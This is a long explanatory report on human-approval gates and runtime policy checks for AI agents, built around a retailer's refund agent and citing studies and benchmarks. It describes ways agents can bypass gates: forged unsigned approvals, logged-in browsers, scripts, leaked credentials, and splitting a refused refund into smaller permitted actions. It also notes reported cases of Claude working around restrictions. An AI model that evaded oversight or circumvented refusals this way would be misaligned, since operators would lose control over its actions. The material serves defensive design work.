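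Some companies mistake a notification for a gate. Bertram (2026), in *Azure Human Approvals*, gives the example of an approval card in Microsoft Teams that a manager can click even though no workflow is waiting for the response. Bertram's first test of a real gate is whether the run stopped before the tool executed and stayed stopped when the software restarted.

### What the manager sees, and the possible answers

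The easiest approval screen to build shows the model's own explanation, such as "I'm refunding the customer because the item arrived damaged." Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, advises against relying on this explanation, because the same model wrote both it and the call. If an injected instruction caused the refund, the explanation may be just as convincing as an honest one.

The screen should show the tool's name and the exact arguments, but few managers will know what order A-20817 was. Holloran therefore has ordinary code look up the order and compute a summary. If the agent misread a $75 order, the summary would read "Refund $750.00 of $75.00", and the manager would probably notice.

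LangChain's framework accepts four answers from a reviewer, including *approve*, *edit* and *reject*. *Approve* runs the call unchanged. *Edit* changes the arguments first, so the manager could correct 750 to 75. The framework then tells the model that a reviewer replaced the call. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because after a large change the model may rethink its approach and call the tool again. *Reject* blocks the call and returns a reason, such as "amount exceeds order total", so the agent can correct itself or explain the problem to the customer.

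The fourth answer, *respond*, is for tools meant to ask a person something. The person's text becomes the tool's result. A manager shouldn't use it to refuse a refund, because the model treats the text as the result of a successful call, and the agent might then tell the customer that the money is on its way.

The manager may also never answer. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes an expense workflow that waits up to seven days and then stops with an error, so the expense goes unpaid. Another sample sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the request after 24. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking a cybersecurity action if its review times out. Blocking is a sensible default for refunds too, though the customer should hear about the delay.

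The software may also change during a long wait. If the retailer updates its agent on Saturday, the state saved on Friday may no longer work with the new version. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the state and keeping the old version of the SDK installed alongside the new one.

### When the agent writes a program

Some agents write a short program that calls several tools, instead of requesting the calls one at a time. IBM's open-source agent CUGA can work this way. Before running the program, CUGA scans it for tools that need approval. If it finds one, it pauses until someone approves, unless the company has configured automatic approval (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026, *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*).

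In Shlomov and colleagues' demonstration, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database. A filter on the user's request blocks this before the agent sees it. The demonstration then assumes that an attacker gets past the filter by rephrasing the request. The agent writes code to delete a database, and the scan pauses it. The example makes a good case for checking what an agent is about to do as well as how the user phrased the request, but it is only one staged scenario. They also report large gains on two benchmarks, but the benchmarks measure how often the agent completes its tasks, and they attribute the gains to other kinds of policy.

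A scan of the code also has a limit that matters for refunds. Suppose the retailer's agent writes this:

```python
for order in late_orders:
    issue_refund(order.id, order.total)
```

The scan finds one call to `issue_refund`, but the program could run it twice or two hundred times, and the refund amounts aren't in the code. A manager who approves the call is therefore approving a rule for issuing refunds without seeing the specific payments.

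Cloudflare's Code Mode instead pauses when the running program reaches the sensitive call, so it can record the actual arguments. After approval, it runs the same code again, reads the results of completed calls from a log, and makes the approved call. The manager sees the real refund amounts before approving them, but two hundred refunds would presumably require two hundred pauses.

### How an approval can come apart from the action

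Microsoft's *Building an operations assistant on Azure that waits for approval* (2026) presents a small sample application in which an assistant proposes to open an incident ticket and a person confirms it. The server stores the proposal as a pending action until then. For the refund, such a record might look like this:

```json
{
  "action_id": "pa-5521",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "args": { "order_id": "A-20817", "amount_usd": 750 },
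  "requested_by": "customer-3391",
  "approver_role": "refund_manager",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-07T17:00:00Z",
  "status": "pending"
}
```

#### The arguments or the rule change

In Microsoft's sample, the server executes the arguments it stored and ignores any that the manager's browser submits with the approval. If the server used the browser's arguments, someone who could alter that message could approve a different refund.

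Even when the arguments are fixed, the data behind them can change before the call runs. Suppose a manager approves "Refund $750.00 of $900.00", and a colleague then refunds $400.00 of the same order. The stored call still matches what the manager approved, but running it would bring the total refunded to more than the customer spent. The refund function should therefore check the remaining balance when it runs.

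The rule that triggered the approval can also change. LangChain's framework evaluates the condition again when the run resumes. Suppose the condition reads the refund limit from a settings table, and someone raises the limit from 500 to 1,000 dollars while the manager is deciding. A 750-dollar refund then no longer needs approval, so the tool runs even if the manager said no. LangChain tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call. The retailer could do this by saving the limit with the request.

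#### One approval runs the action twice

A refund could be paid twice if a manager double-clicks, or if the server crashes after paying it but before recording the payment. Microsoft's sample lets an action start only if it is pending, and changes its status to "executing" in the same step, so a second click can't start it again. The sample also sends the action's ID as an idempotency key, which lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. These protections work only while the application runs as a single process, because the sample keeps its records in memory. If the retailer ran two copies of the server, it would need a shared database.

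Holloran suggests using the tool call's ID as the key. That prevents a replay of the same call, but if the model requests the same refund again, the new call has a new ID. The gate must treat it as a new request and require a new approval.

Frameworks themselves can cause an approved tool to run twice. If an application sends LangChain several answers to approval requests at once and one is invalid, the tools for the other answers can run while their approvals still appear as pending. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time. *Human-in-the-loop approvals* (2026), a developer's guide to Microsoft's Agent Framework, describes a bug in which a later, unrelated message in the same conversation could make a Microsoft-hosted agent run an approved tool again without asking anyone.

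The bug was open in July 2026. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists stronger "approval and replay safety" in a November release, so it may have been fixed. The guide's test is still worth running on any framework, by approving an action, sending several unrelated messages, and checking that the action happened only once.

Dogwood's single-use rule can also stop a repeat at the gateway, because each completed transfer uses up the approval before it. A retailer adapting AWS's sample would need to add a real approval tool, because the sample's "approval" is an ordinary balance lookup that the agent can make at any time. The retailer would also need a condition that matches the order and the amount, because the sample rule doesn't compare amounts or accounts. In a refund version, an approval for $510 would therefore allow a refund of $990.

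#### The approval is too old or too broad

An approval given on Friday may be wrong by Monday if the customer has since decided to keep the item. AWS's sample limits approvals to one hour, and Caldeira's demonstration, in which a person approves a database migration, uses tokens that expire after five minutes. Microsoft's sample has no expiry, and its author lists expiry among the things to add before production.

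An approval can also cover more than the manager intended. OpenAI's SDK has an option to approve a tool for the rest of the run, and the saved state preserves that choice. A manager who selects that option for a $750 refund also approves any later refund in that run, whatever the amount. The retailer should leave this option out of the approval screen for tools that move money.

#### The approver lacks authority

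The application has to identify who approves or rejects a call. In Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, a tutorial for its Agent Framework, the application returns the decision to the agent as a true-or-false value in a user message, and the sample code doesn't check who gave it. Bertram notes that Microsoft's hosting service, Foundry, has no approver role and no built-in approval record, so developers must build both.

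Bertram recommends turning off shared access keys before building anything else. A shared key doesn't identify who used it, and if the address that resumes a run accepts one, anyone who finds the key can approve a refund. Some servers may keep accepting a disabled key for minutes or hours, so the developer should test that the old key no longer works.

Besides identifying the person, the gate also has to check that they're allowed to approve the call. Microsoft's sample requires the person who confirms an action to be the person who requested it. That makes sense for an engineer opening a ticket, but it would let the retailer's customers approve their own refunds. The retailer needs approval from someone else with the right role, and Holloran would check that role again at execution, since it may have changed while the call was waiting. The approver should also be someone who is allowed to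 issue the refund by hand. Otherwise a junior employee could use the agent to make payments they aren't allowed to make themselves.

#### The agent produces the approval itself

An agent may be able to fake an approval even when the rule doesn't use the model's own arguments. Caldeira's demonstration signs the MCP token, so the client can't change which migration it refers to. But the client sends the answer in a separate, unsigned field, so an agent that can run its own code inside the client might be able to send a "yes" that no person gave.

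The approval should therefore reach the gate through a channel that the agent can't write to, such as a page that requires the manager's login. That protection fails if the agent controls a browser where the manager is already logged in.

Sometimes a company deliberately lets software approve calls. OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to decide, and CUGA can be set to approve automatically. An "approved" entry in a log therefore doesn't prove that a person looked at the call, so the log should also record whether a person or a rule made the decision.

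#### Two approvals from one person

For a very large refund, the retailer may want two managers to agree. Dogwood's `count` can't ensure this, because it counts events, not people. Each event records who made the request, but if the agent calls the approval tool both times, that field identifies the agent's session instead of the managers.

The approval system is a better place to check that approvals come from different people. Cloudflare's sample keeps a list of user IDs, rejects a second approval from the same ID and releases the action when enough people have approved. But it accepts the ID as an argument from whoever calls it, so one person could approve twice by sending two different IDs. A production version has to take the ID from the approver's login.

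### Guarded commits

A company has to get all of these checks right, and they may run in different programs. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining them into a single test immediately before an irreversible action. Its main example is merging a coding agent's pull request, but the design also fits the refund.

They start from a weakness of ordinary logs. A log entry may state that a manager approved, but not which refund, under which version of the rules or on what evidence. It also describes the past and doesn't control what happens next. In their design, the decision goes into a ledger, an append-only record to which software can add entries but whose existing entries it can't alter. The entry contains a snapshot of what the manager saw, the manager's identity and credentials, the policy version and the time. A separate program called the adapter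 then carries out the refund, but only if the entry meets four conditions:

1. The approval covers the path that the workflow actually took. Suppose refunds for damaged goods need a manager, while those for suspected fraud need the fraud team. A manager's approval then doesn't release a refund that went down the fraud path. Trusted software reports the path, never the model.
2. The approver decided under the policy version and ledger state that the system fixed when the transaction began.
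3. The action is identical to the one the person approved.
4. If an earlier decision or an automatic rule replaced a fresh review, that shortcut was valid.

The third condition relies on a hash, a short value computed from data, which in practice changes whenever the data changes. The adapter computes the hash of the refund it is about to issue and compares it with the hash in the ledger. If the manager edits the refund, for example by correcting 750 to 75, the ledger entry holds three hashes: H<sub>pre</sub> for the original, H<sub>Δ</sub> for the edit and H<sub>post</sub> for the result. The adapter may then issue only the refund that matches H<sub>post</sub>, and any later change to the refund invalidates the approval.

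The system can reuse an earlier decision only if it meets four conditions. The earlier case must match the current one, its reviewer must still have the required authority, the system must write a new entry that points back to the original decision, and the original can't itself be a reused decision. The fourth condition prevents a chain of reuse from extending a decision too far.

Fixing the policy version lets people reconstruct later why the adapter released a refund. It also keeps the old rules in force for refunds that were waiting when the rules changed, so a retailer that lowers its limit because of a wave of fraud should also cancel those refunds.

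If the payment system fails after the decision is recorded in the ledger, the adapter retries with an idempotency key derived from the ledger entry. Whether the customer is paid exactly once then depends on the payment system using that key to detect repeat requests.

The design covers only one decision-maker per gate, so it doesn't yet solve the two-manager problem. It also can't establish that the manager was right to approve.

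### Keeping the key away from the agent

None of these conditions matter if the agent can call the payment system directly. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this used to be less of a problem, because a person who approved a merge on GitHub typically held the session token that authorised it. Now an agent may hold that token while the person reviews the change somewhere else.

Their design depends on credential confinement, which means keeping the key that authorises an action in the gate and out of the agent's reach. They describe three ways to do it:

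- The system can issue a short-lived token for one transaction, one action and one version of the approved item, and give it only to the adapter.
- Network restrictions can prevent the agent from reaching the payment system except through a proxy that checks for a valid approval.
- The operating system can isolate the agent from the key and leave it a single function, which asks the adapter to act.

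Combining these methods should be fairly easy for a customer-service agent, because the retailer decides which tools the agent has and can keep the payment key on another server. It is harder for coding agents on a developer's computer. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that Claude Code and Cursor, another coding tool, restrict access to files and the network but typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials. An agent could use those credentials to bypass the adapter.

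When the key is confined, an attacker who takes over the agent can prevent refunds but can't forge an approval. An attacker can still defeat this guarantee by controlling any of four other components: the adapter, the service that writes to the ledger, the program that checks the plan, or the program that manages transactions.

### How many reviews could past decisions replace?

Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded decisions from public datasets to see how often a past decision could replace a new review. The decisions covered pull requests written by coding agents, machine translations for Wikipedia, and suggestions from a writing assistant. They reused a decision only when an earlier case matched exactly. For a pull request, the repository, policy version, test results and code change had to match, apart from formatting details such as line endings.

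Two of the datasets then got automatic rules for skipping review. A pull request could skip review if it changed only documentation and passed the other checks. A translation passage could skip review if it was short, low-risk, and passed checks on terminology and structure.

| Decisions | Records | Reviews avoided by exact reuse | Reviews avoided with a rule added | Disagreement with the recorded decisions after adding the rule |
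|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | no rule | 27.6% (reuse only) |

For pull requests, exact reuse would have avoided about 300 of 33,056 reviews, because the same change rarely comes up twice. The documentation rule raised the number avoided to about 2,800, and the outcome differed from the recorded decision in only about 1% of those.

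The translation rule did much worse. In roughly 63% of the reviews it skipped, the human had decided differently, often by smoothing clumsy sentences or moving phrases, which the automatic checks couldn't detect. The ledger made it possible to trace these extra disagreements to that one rule. They weren't necessarily errors by the rule, since the reviewer may have been wrong or changed something trivial, but a company shouldn't use a rule with that record to skip reviews.

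The study did not test a deployed system or compare the design with an existing approval process. The datasets contain no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the replay couldn't apply that part of the fourth condition, and real savings from reuse might be lower. In a separate test, the program that checks plans correctly sorted 999 artificial plans, some of which had missing, wrong or incomplete approval steps. This is some evidence that the algorithm works, but no test examined whether an agent could bypass the adapter or access its key.

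Reusing an approval only for exactly matching calls would probably not save the retailer any reviews. Each refund is for a particular order, so the match has to include the order number, and a manager should see any second request to refund the same order.

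## What does a runtime gate guarantee, and what does it miss?

Suppose the retailer's records show that a 300-dollar refund ran through the gate. If the gate works as designed, the retailer can conclude two things:

- The policy in force at that moment permitted that principal to call that tool with those arguments, given the history on record.
- Any approval that the policy required existed.

This guarantee applies to one call at one moment. It doesn't establish that the customer deserved the refund or that the manager was right to approve it. In *Agenra* (2026), an agent policy language with a mathematically verified core, the gate checks that an approval exists and then uses it up, but it can't check the reviewer's judgement.

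### Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate can block an agent's actions, but it can't make the agent act. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes this limit precise using the concept of a *safety property*, a rule for which every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can undo it. "No customer receives more than 1,000 dollars a day" is a safety property because any violation happens at the particular refund that takes the day's total past 1,000 dollars.

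Ray requires a gate to be *sound*, meaning the actions it lets through never break the rule, and *transparent*, meaning it never blocks or changes anything in a run that obeys the rule. Ray proves that a gate can be both only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can determine, from its memory and the facts available to it, which next steps are still allowed. For example, Cedar alone can't enforce the daily refund limit because it has no memory of earlier refunds.

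"Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation email" is not a safety property, because the email might still arrive however long the customer has waited. If the gate allows the refund and the email never comes, the gate can't take the money back. Blocking the refund may stop an agent that would have sent the email a second later. The retailer can avoid the problem by having the refund function send the email itself.

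A gate that can hold calls can instead hold the refund until the agent requests the email, then release it. *Kairos* (2026) develops this idea into a full system. A gate that must decide at once often lacks relevant facts, such as what the user intended, so it will block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. Holding an action allows time to gather more of these facts. But the agent may carry on as if the action had happened, so the gate has to notify the agent if it later rejects the action.

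Ray also examines whether software can tell in advance if a set of rules could ever block anything. If the rules use two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can answer this in every case. If the counters only go up, as a running total of refunds does, a program can answer it under some further restrictions. AWS's analysis tool doesn't support temporal policies, but a tool that analyzes simple caps could probably be written.

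### Every route has to pass the gate

The security researcher James Anderson set out three conditions for a trustworthy gate in the 1970s, and *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies them to agents. The first is complete mediation, which means the gate runs on every access, whatever the route to the action. The gate must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

Most research on gates assumes complete mediation. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that no action can have an outside effect without passing its check. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) excludes calls an agent makes outside the software connected to its gate. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves theorems about defences under seven assumptions, and names two kinds of agent for which the assumptions fail. One carries memory between sessions through its retrieval system,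 and the other uses a browser that the gate doesn't control.

A browser can easily give an agent a way around the gate. Suppose the retailer gives its agent a browser to track parcels, and the browser is still logged in to the payment provider's website. The agent could then issue a refund by clicking a button there, without calling `issue_refund`. The gate would have nothing to check, and its log would have no record of the refund.

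Cloud services also have gaps. AWS warns that its temporal policies don't control requests between a gateway and an agent hosted in a different account or region. If requests also pass through a component that the company runs, such as a third-party gateway, the company must write code that makes the component forward a token tying the requests to the session.

#### A short command that runs a long script

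An agent with a tool for running commands might write a file called `cleanup.py` in one call and run it in the next:

```
python cleanup.py
```

When an agent runs a script, the command might contain only the script's file name, so a rule that checks the command can't detect whether the script deletes ten thousand customer records or sends requests straight to the payment system. The gate could check the file before allowing the command, but this isn't enough because a script can download more code or assemble its commands while it runs.

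The control is more reliable at the point where effects leave the agent's machine. The monitor in *Kairos* handles every event that enters or leaves the host, so it would also catch requests from a script. But a gate at this level may receive a raw web request instead of a field called `amount_usd`, which makes the refund rule harder to write. For most companies, it would be simpler not to give a customer-service agent a command line.

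#### Another action runs during the pause

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, another action from the same step could still run while the approval was pending. Suppose the agent requests the 750-dollar refund and, in the same step, emails the customer that the money is on its way. The manager rejects the refund, but the customer already has the email.

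Khan calls this a mismatch between what operators expect and what frameworks deliver, and leaves open whether it is a bug. A developer who required approval only for refunds might consider the behavior correct, but an operator who is told that the run is "paused" will probably assume that nothing is happening.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, LangChain's system for building them. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval ran during the pause, and none of the 694 later actions did. Real models sometimes cause this by putting a sensitive call and another call in the same turn. On ten tasks, GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, though Khan wrote those tasks to make the combination possible. In more natural customer-service conversations, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem should be rare unless injected text provokes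 it.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must admit every action before it takes effect. While an approval is pending, SoundGate holds the other actions. This works only if no action can bypass the gate, a condition called complete mediation. Khan uses the operating system to enforce it for network traffic.

### Facts, keys and tools that the gate has to trust

A correct rule gives the wrong verdict if it is applied to wrong facts. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a test of an airline's customer-service agent in which a customer gives a false time to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The agent handled this case correctly in all 16 runs with a gate that read the booking database, and in at most one of 16 without the gate. A clearer instruction in the prompt wouldn't have helped, because the model was wrong about the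 booking, not the rule.

The gate also depends on confining the agent's credentials, which tend to accumulate during a session. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes an agent that receives an email token for one task and still has it during the next, unrelated task. An attacker who takes over the agent during the second task can also send email. Microsoft's toolkit doesn't track or revoke such tokens, so the company recommends short-lived credentials from a separate system.

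The tools must also do what their names say. The gate checks the name `get_order` and an order number, but the code behind the name determines what happens. If a developer changes that function so that it also marks the order as returned, a rule that permits lookups will permit returns too, because the call itself hasn't changed.

For the same reason, a log of verdicts doesn't show whether the actions succeeded. Microsoft points out that its audit trail records what the agent attempted and whether the gate allowed it, but not the outcome in the outside world. The retailer has to check the payment system to find out whether the customer received the 300 dollars.

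### Gates that let calls through when something breaks

The guarantee also requires the gate to block a call when the gate itself fails, which isn't always the default. Reddy and colleagues built their checks to fail open, so if a check crashes, the call runs anyway. They did this to keep bugs in the checks from blocking legitimate work. That makes sense in a simulation, but not for a retailer issuing refunds.

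Microsoft's toolkit denies a call if evaluating a rule causes an error, but it allows every call if no rules are loaded. According to Microsoft, a developer can add the toolkit to an agent, forget the policy files, and still see the agent listed as "governed" on a dashboard. For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies every call unless a rule allows it. A simple extra precaution would be to request a forbidden refund in a test account after every software update and check that the gate refuses it.

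Cancelling a run doesn't reliably block a call either. In all six frameworks Khan tested, at least one type of tool could finish its work after the operator cancelled the run. For example, if a refund is already in progress, cancelling the run may only stop the agent from reporting it, and the refund still goes through.

### Permitted calls that do harm

Even when every assumption holds, a gate allows whatever its rules permit, and some of that can be harmful.

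Tool calls that are each allowed can cause harm in combination. In Microsoft's example, an agent may read the customer database and may also post to Slack, so it can post the customer list in a public channel. The toolkit checks each call on its own, although Microsoft plans to add rules for sequences. Temporal policies can already forbid a Slack post after a database read, but that rule would also block harmless posts, such as a note that the agent has finished its work. Someone also has to think of each combination in advance, and an agent with 30 tools has 870 ordered pairs of different tools, not counting longer sequences.

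Other permitted calls are wrong, such as the 75-dollar refund to the wrong customer, or an email with a delivery date that the model made up. Microsoft lists invented content in a permitted call among the things its toolkit doesn't detect. A gate can catch such an error only if it can look up the correct value. It could check the delivery date against the shipping system, but it has no comparable source for whether a customer's complaint about a stained sofa is justified.

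### Why denying a call doesn't deny the outcome

After the gate refuses the 750-dollar refund, the agent can still try to satisfy the customer with other tool calls. It might issue two refunds of 375 dollars, add 750 dollars of store credit, or send a free replacement. The gate may permit each of these, and an agent could choose any of them without bad intent or an attacker's influence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact in those found so far.

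Ray measured how refusals affect an agent by running the same 389 attacked tasks with and without a gate. The gates were small judge models. With the stricter one, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and five succeeded only when it was on. With the more lenient one, 29 succeeded only with the gate off and 22 only with it on, a difference that could easily be chance. Ray concludes that a refusal can lead the agent to try something else, which sometimes results in a successful attack that wouldn't have happened otherwise. In a larger test, the stricter judge blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

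This makes a new rule hard to test from logs alone. A company can compute which past calls the rule would have blocked, but not what the agent would have done next. Ray proves this with two artificial systems whose logs are identical when no gate is present. After a refusal, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. AgentCore's log-only mode has the same limitation, since the agent never receives a refusal. Before relying on a rule, the retailer should also run the agent against a test copy of its systems with the rule switched on.

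The wording of a refusal matters too. Reddy and colleagues' checks give a reason with each refusal, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the reasons rather than the blocks. But an explanation such as "refunds over 500 dollars need approval" also reveals the limit to an attacker who is steering the agent. The theorems in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* assume that a refusal has no effect the model can observe, and the paper treats visible refusals as a separate case. For the retailer, a clear explanation is probably worth the risk, since customers could find a 500-dollar limit by trial and error anyway, but a vague refusal may be better for a fraud rule.

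To prevent an outcome, the retailer has to write a rule about it. For example, the retailer could limit the total value a customer receives for an order, whether as refunds, credit or replacements, and enforce the limit in the order system that all three tools use. That would stop the two refunds of $375 as well as the single refund of $750. The limit still wouldn't cover a form of compensation that nobody had thought to include.

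### How well gates perform in tests

The results below come from benchmarks and company test machines. None of them measures how a gate performed with real customers.

#### Rules in the prompt

Microsoft's test of prompt-only rules used 60 prompts based on a public list of risks for AI agents, 45 of them adversarial and 15 valid requests. When safety instructions in the prompt were the only control, the violation rate was 26.67%.

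That percentage could mean 12 of the 45 adversarial prompts or 16 of all 60. Microsoft writes that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, which points to 12 of 45. The sample is small either way, and the rate can't be applied to another company's agent because Microsoft chose the prompts. The result does show that at least one model broke written rules fairly often when given adversarial prompts.

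PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, a vendor's blog post, reports a 0% violation rate for the same scenarios with Microsoft's gate switched on. A gate should score close to zero when its rules cover the test scenarios, so this is mainly a check that the software works. The number of valid requests the gate blocked, out of 15, would be more informative.

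#### Four small checks for an airline agent

Reddy and colleagues ran the most careful test of simple rules, using the airline tasks from τ²-bench. In this benchmark, an agent helps a simulated customer, and an evaluator then checks the final state of the database. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the written policy forbids. As a result, 78% of the agent's failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error.

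The researchers added four checks in ordinary Python. Each reads the proposed call and the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate across five runs of each of 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8%. A second round with 15 new runs per task gave nearly the same rise in success rate, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

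Blocking calls helps an agent complete more tasks in this benchmark because a forbidden cancellation that goes through makes the task fail permanently. If the gate rejects the call, the agent can still do something else.

The four checks varied widely in quality. The table shows how often each one rejected a call in the researchers' runs, and how often the rejected call was part of the correct solution.

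| Check | What it is meant to block | Rejections | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | cancellations that the policy forbids | 161 | 0 |
| Read first | changes to a record the agent hasn't read | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage | wrongly priced or forbidden baggage changes | 42 | 40 |
| Passenger count | changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42. It was as deterministic as the cancellation check, but it repeated the same mistake. Altogether, 60 of the 302 rejections blocked legitimate work. A company that looked only at the overall success rate would have kept the baggage check, because the cancellation check's good results hid the baggage check's errors.

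A rejection also doesn't ensure that the agent recovers. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times.

The improvement depends on the tools not checking requests themselves. In the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden requests, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with a set of them. The drop could be due to chance, and a bug in one of the checks explains much of it. If the retailer's refund function already enforces the $500 limit, a second check in the gate won't improve the agent's results, though it is still a backup.

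GPT-4o mini is a weak model by current standards. With GPT-5.2, the checks raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the lower end of the uncertainty range for the gain is close to zero. Current models probably attempt fewer forbidden changes, which would leave less for the checks to correct. The researchers wrote the checks using the same policy and tasks they tested them on, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

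#### ActGov: stopping injections at the cost of some tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested a more elaborate gate, ActGov, against prompt injection. Before deployment, a language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and examples of attacks. A solver looks for cases where the rules would violate security requirements, and people review the result. During use, ActGov describes each call through a fixed set of facts, such as whether an argument came from untrusted content, and applies the rules to them. The rules are deterministic, but a model supplies some of the facts, so an error by that model can still lead to a wrong verdict.

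The researchers used AgentDojo, the benchmark from Progent's tests, and the newer AgentDyn, in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. They developed the rules on half of each benchmark's attacks and tested them on the other half. These are the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent:

| Benchmark and defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
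|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 6.1% | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| AgentDojo, Progent | 0.8% | 81.6% | 79.9% |
| AgentDojo, ActGov | 0.0% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| AgentDyn, no defence | 8.6% | 76.7% | 72.9% |
| AgentDyn, Progent | 1.4% | 21.7% | 24.3% |
| AgentDyn, ActGov | 0.7% | 60.0% | 51.1% |

In 280 attack attempts on AgentDyn, ActGov reduced the number of successful attacks from about 24 to two, but the agent also completed about 61 fewer of its users' tasks. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an attack would do. A bank would probably accept it for transfers, but a retailer whose agent mostly answers questions about parcels might not. With another model, Qwen3.6-flash, ActGov did better and did not reduce task completion when there was no attack.

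ActGov kept far more of the agent's usefulness than Progent on AgentDyn. On AgentDojo, Progent let the agent complete more tasks and stopped nearly as many attacks as ActGov, so neither system is better on both benchmarks.

ActGov blocks many legitimate tasks that its rules weren't written for. When it applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under rules made for AgentDyn. When it applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. A gate that denies by default will stay secure when a company adds new tools and tasks, but it will block most of the new work until someone extends the rules.

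#### AEGIS: looking for suspicious text

AEGIS, by Yuan and colleagues, takes a different approach that needs little knowledge of the business. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks, such as database commands hidden in a search term. It then applies the company's own rules, and it can hold risky calls for a person to review.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers collected from published techniques. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them ordinary database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common attack. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 similar calls a day would cause about 12 false alarms daily. The researchers describe the harmless calls as "production-like", so they didn't come from a live system.

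The perfect score is weak evidence that AEGIS would stop new attacks, because its patterns and the test collection both draw on known techniques. The researchers note that the system may miss variants it has no pattern for. Many kinds of harmful requests also contain no suspicious text for the patterns to match. For example, AEGIS would stop a request to refund 750 dollars on order A-20817 only if the retailer had written a rule about refunds.

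### How much delay a gate adds

Evaluating rules takes very little time. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) found a median delay of 0.07 milliseconds per action for its full set of checks, and 0.42 milliseconds for the slowest 1%. Writing the tamper-evident audit log took about two thirds of the median time. The test ran inside a single program with no network, so it leaves out most of what slows down a real installation. For agents that communicate across several machines, Microsoft expects a delay of 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction.

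Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for AEGIS on a local installation, including a request to a separate gateway program. Khan's SoundGate added about one millisecond per change in simulated customer-service conversations and refused no legitimate changes. A language model usually takes between a fifth of a second and several seconds to reply, so customers won't notice delays of this size. A gate that calls a model, as ActGov does for some of its facts, will probably be slower.

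Customers notice delays only when a call waits for a person. AEGIS then stops the agent completely, checks every two seconds for an operator's decision, and gives the operator five minutes to decide.

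## Do people catch harmful calls when asked to approve them?

In recent experiments, people approved from a quarter to more than four fifths of the harmful requests, and they typically decided in well under a minute. People seldom spend five minutes checking a refund, though that would be plenty of time.

### One dangerous command in a working session

The largest controlled test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only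 the text had changed.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures imply this overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so having a person review everything the classifier allowed would have added little in this test. Someone who sees only a few requests a day might do better.

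The testers were also working in a vendor's test environment, where they had little to lose. A developer whose own company's database was at risk would probably look harder. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The study doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. But the gap is very large, and these objections may not fully explain it.

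### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The approval rate therefore can't show that many users click without reading, although Anthropic takes it as a sign of this and may well be right that they do.

Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *a* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer approves, and *m* the share of harmful requests that the reviewer approves by mistake. The overall approval rate is then:

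(1 − *h*) × *a* + *h* × *m*

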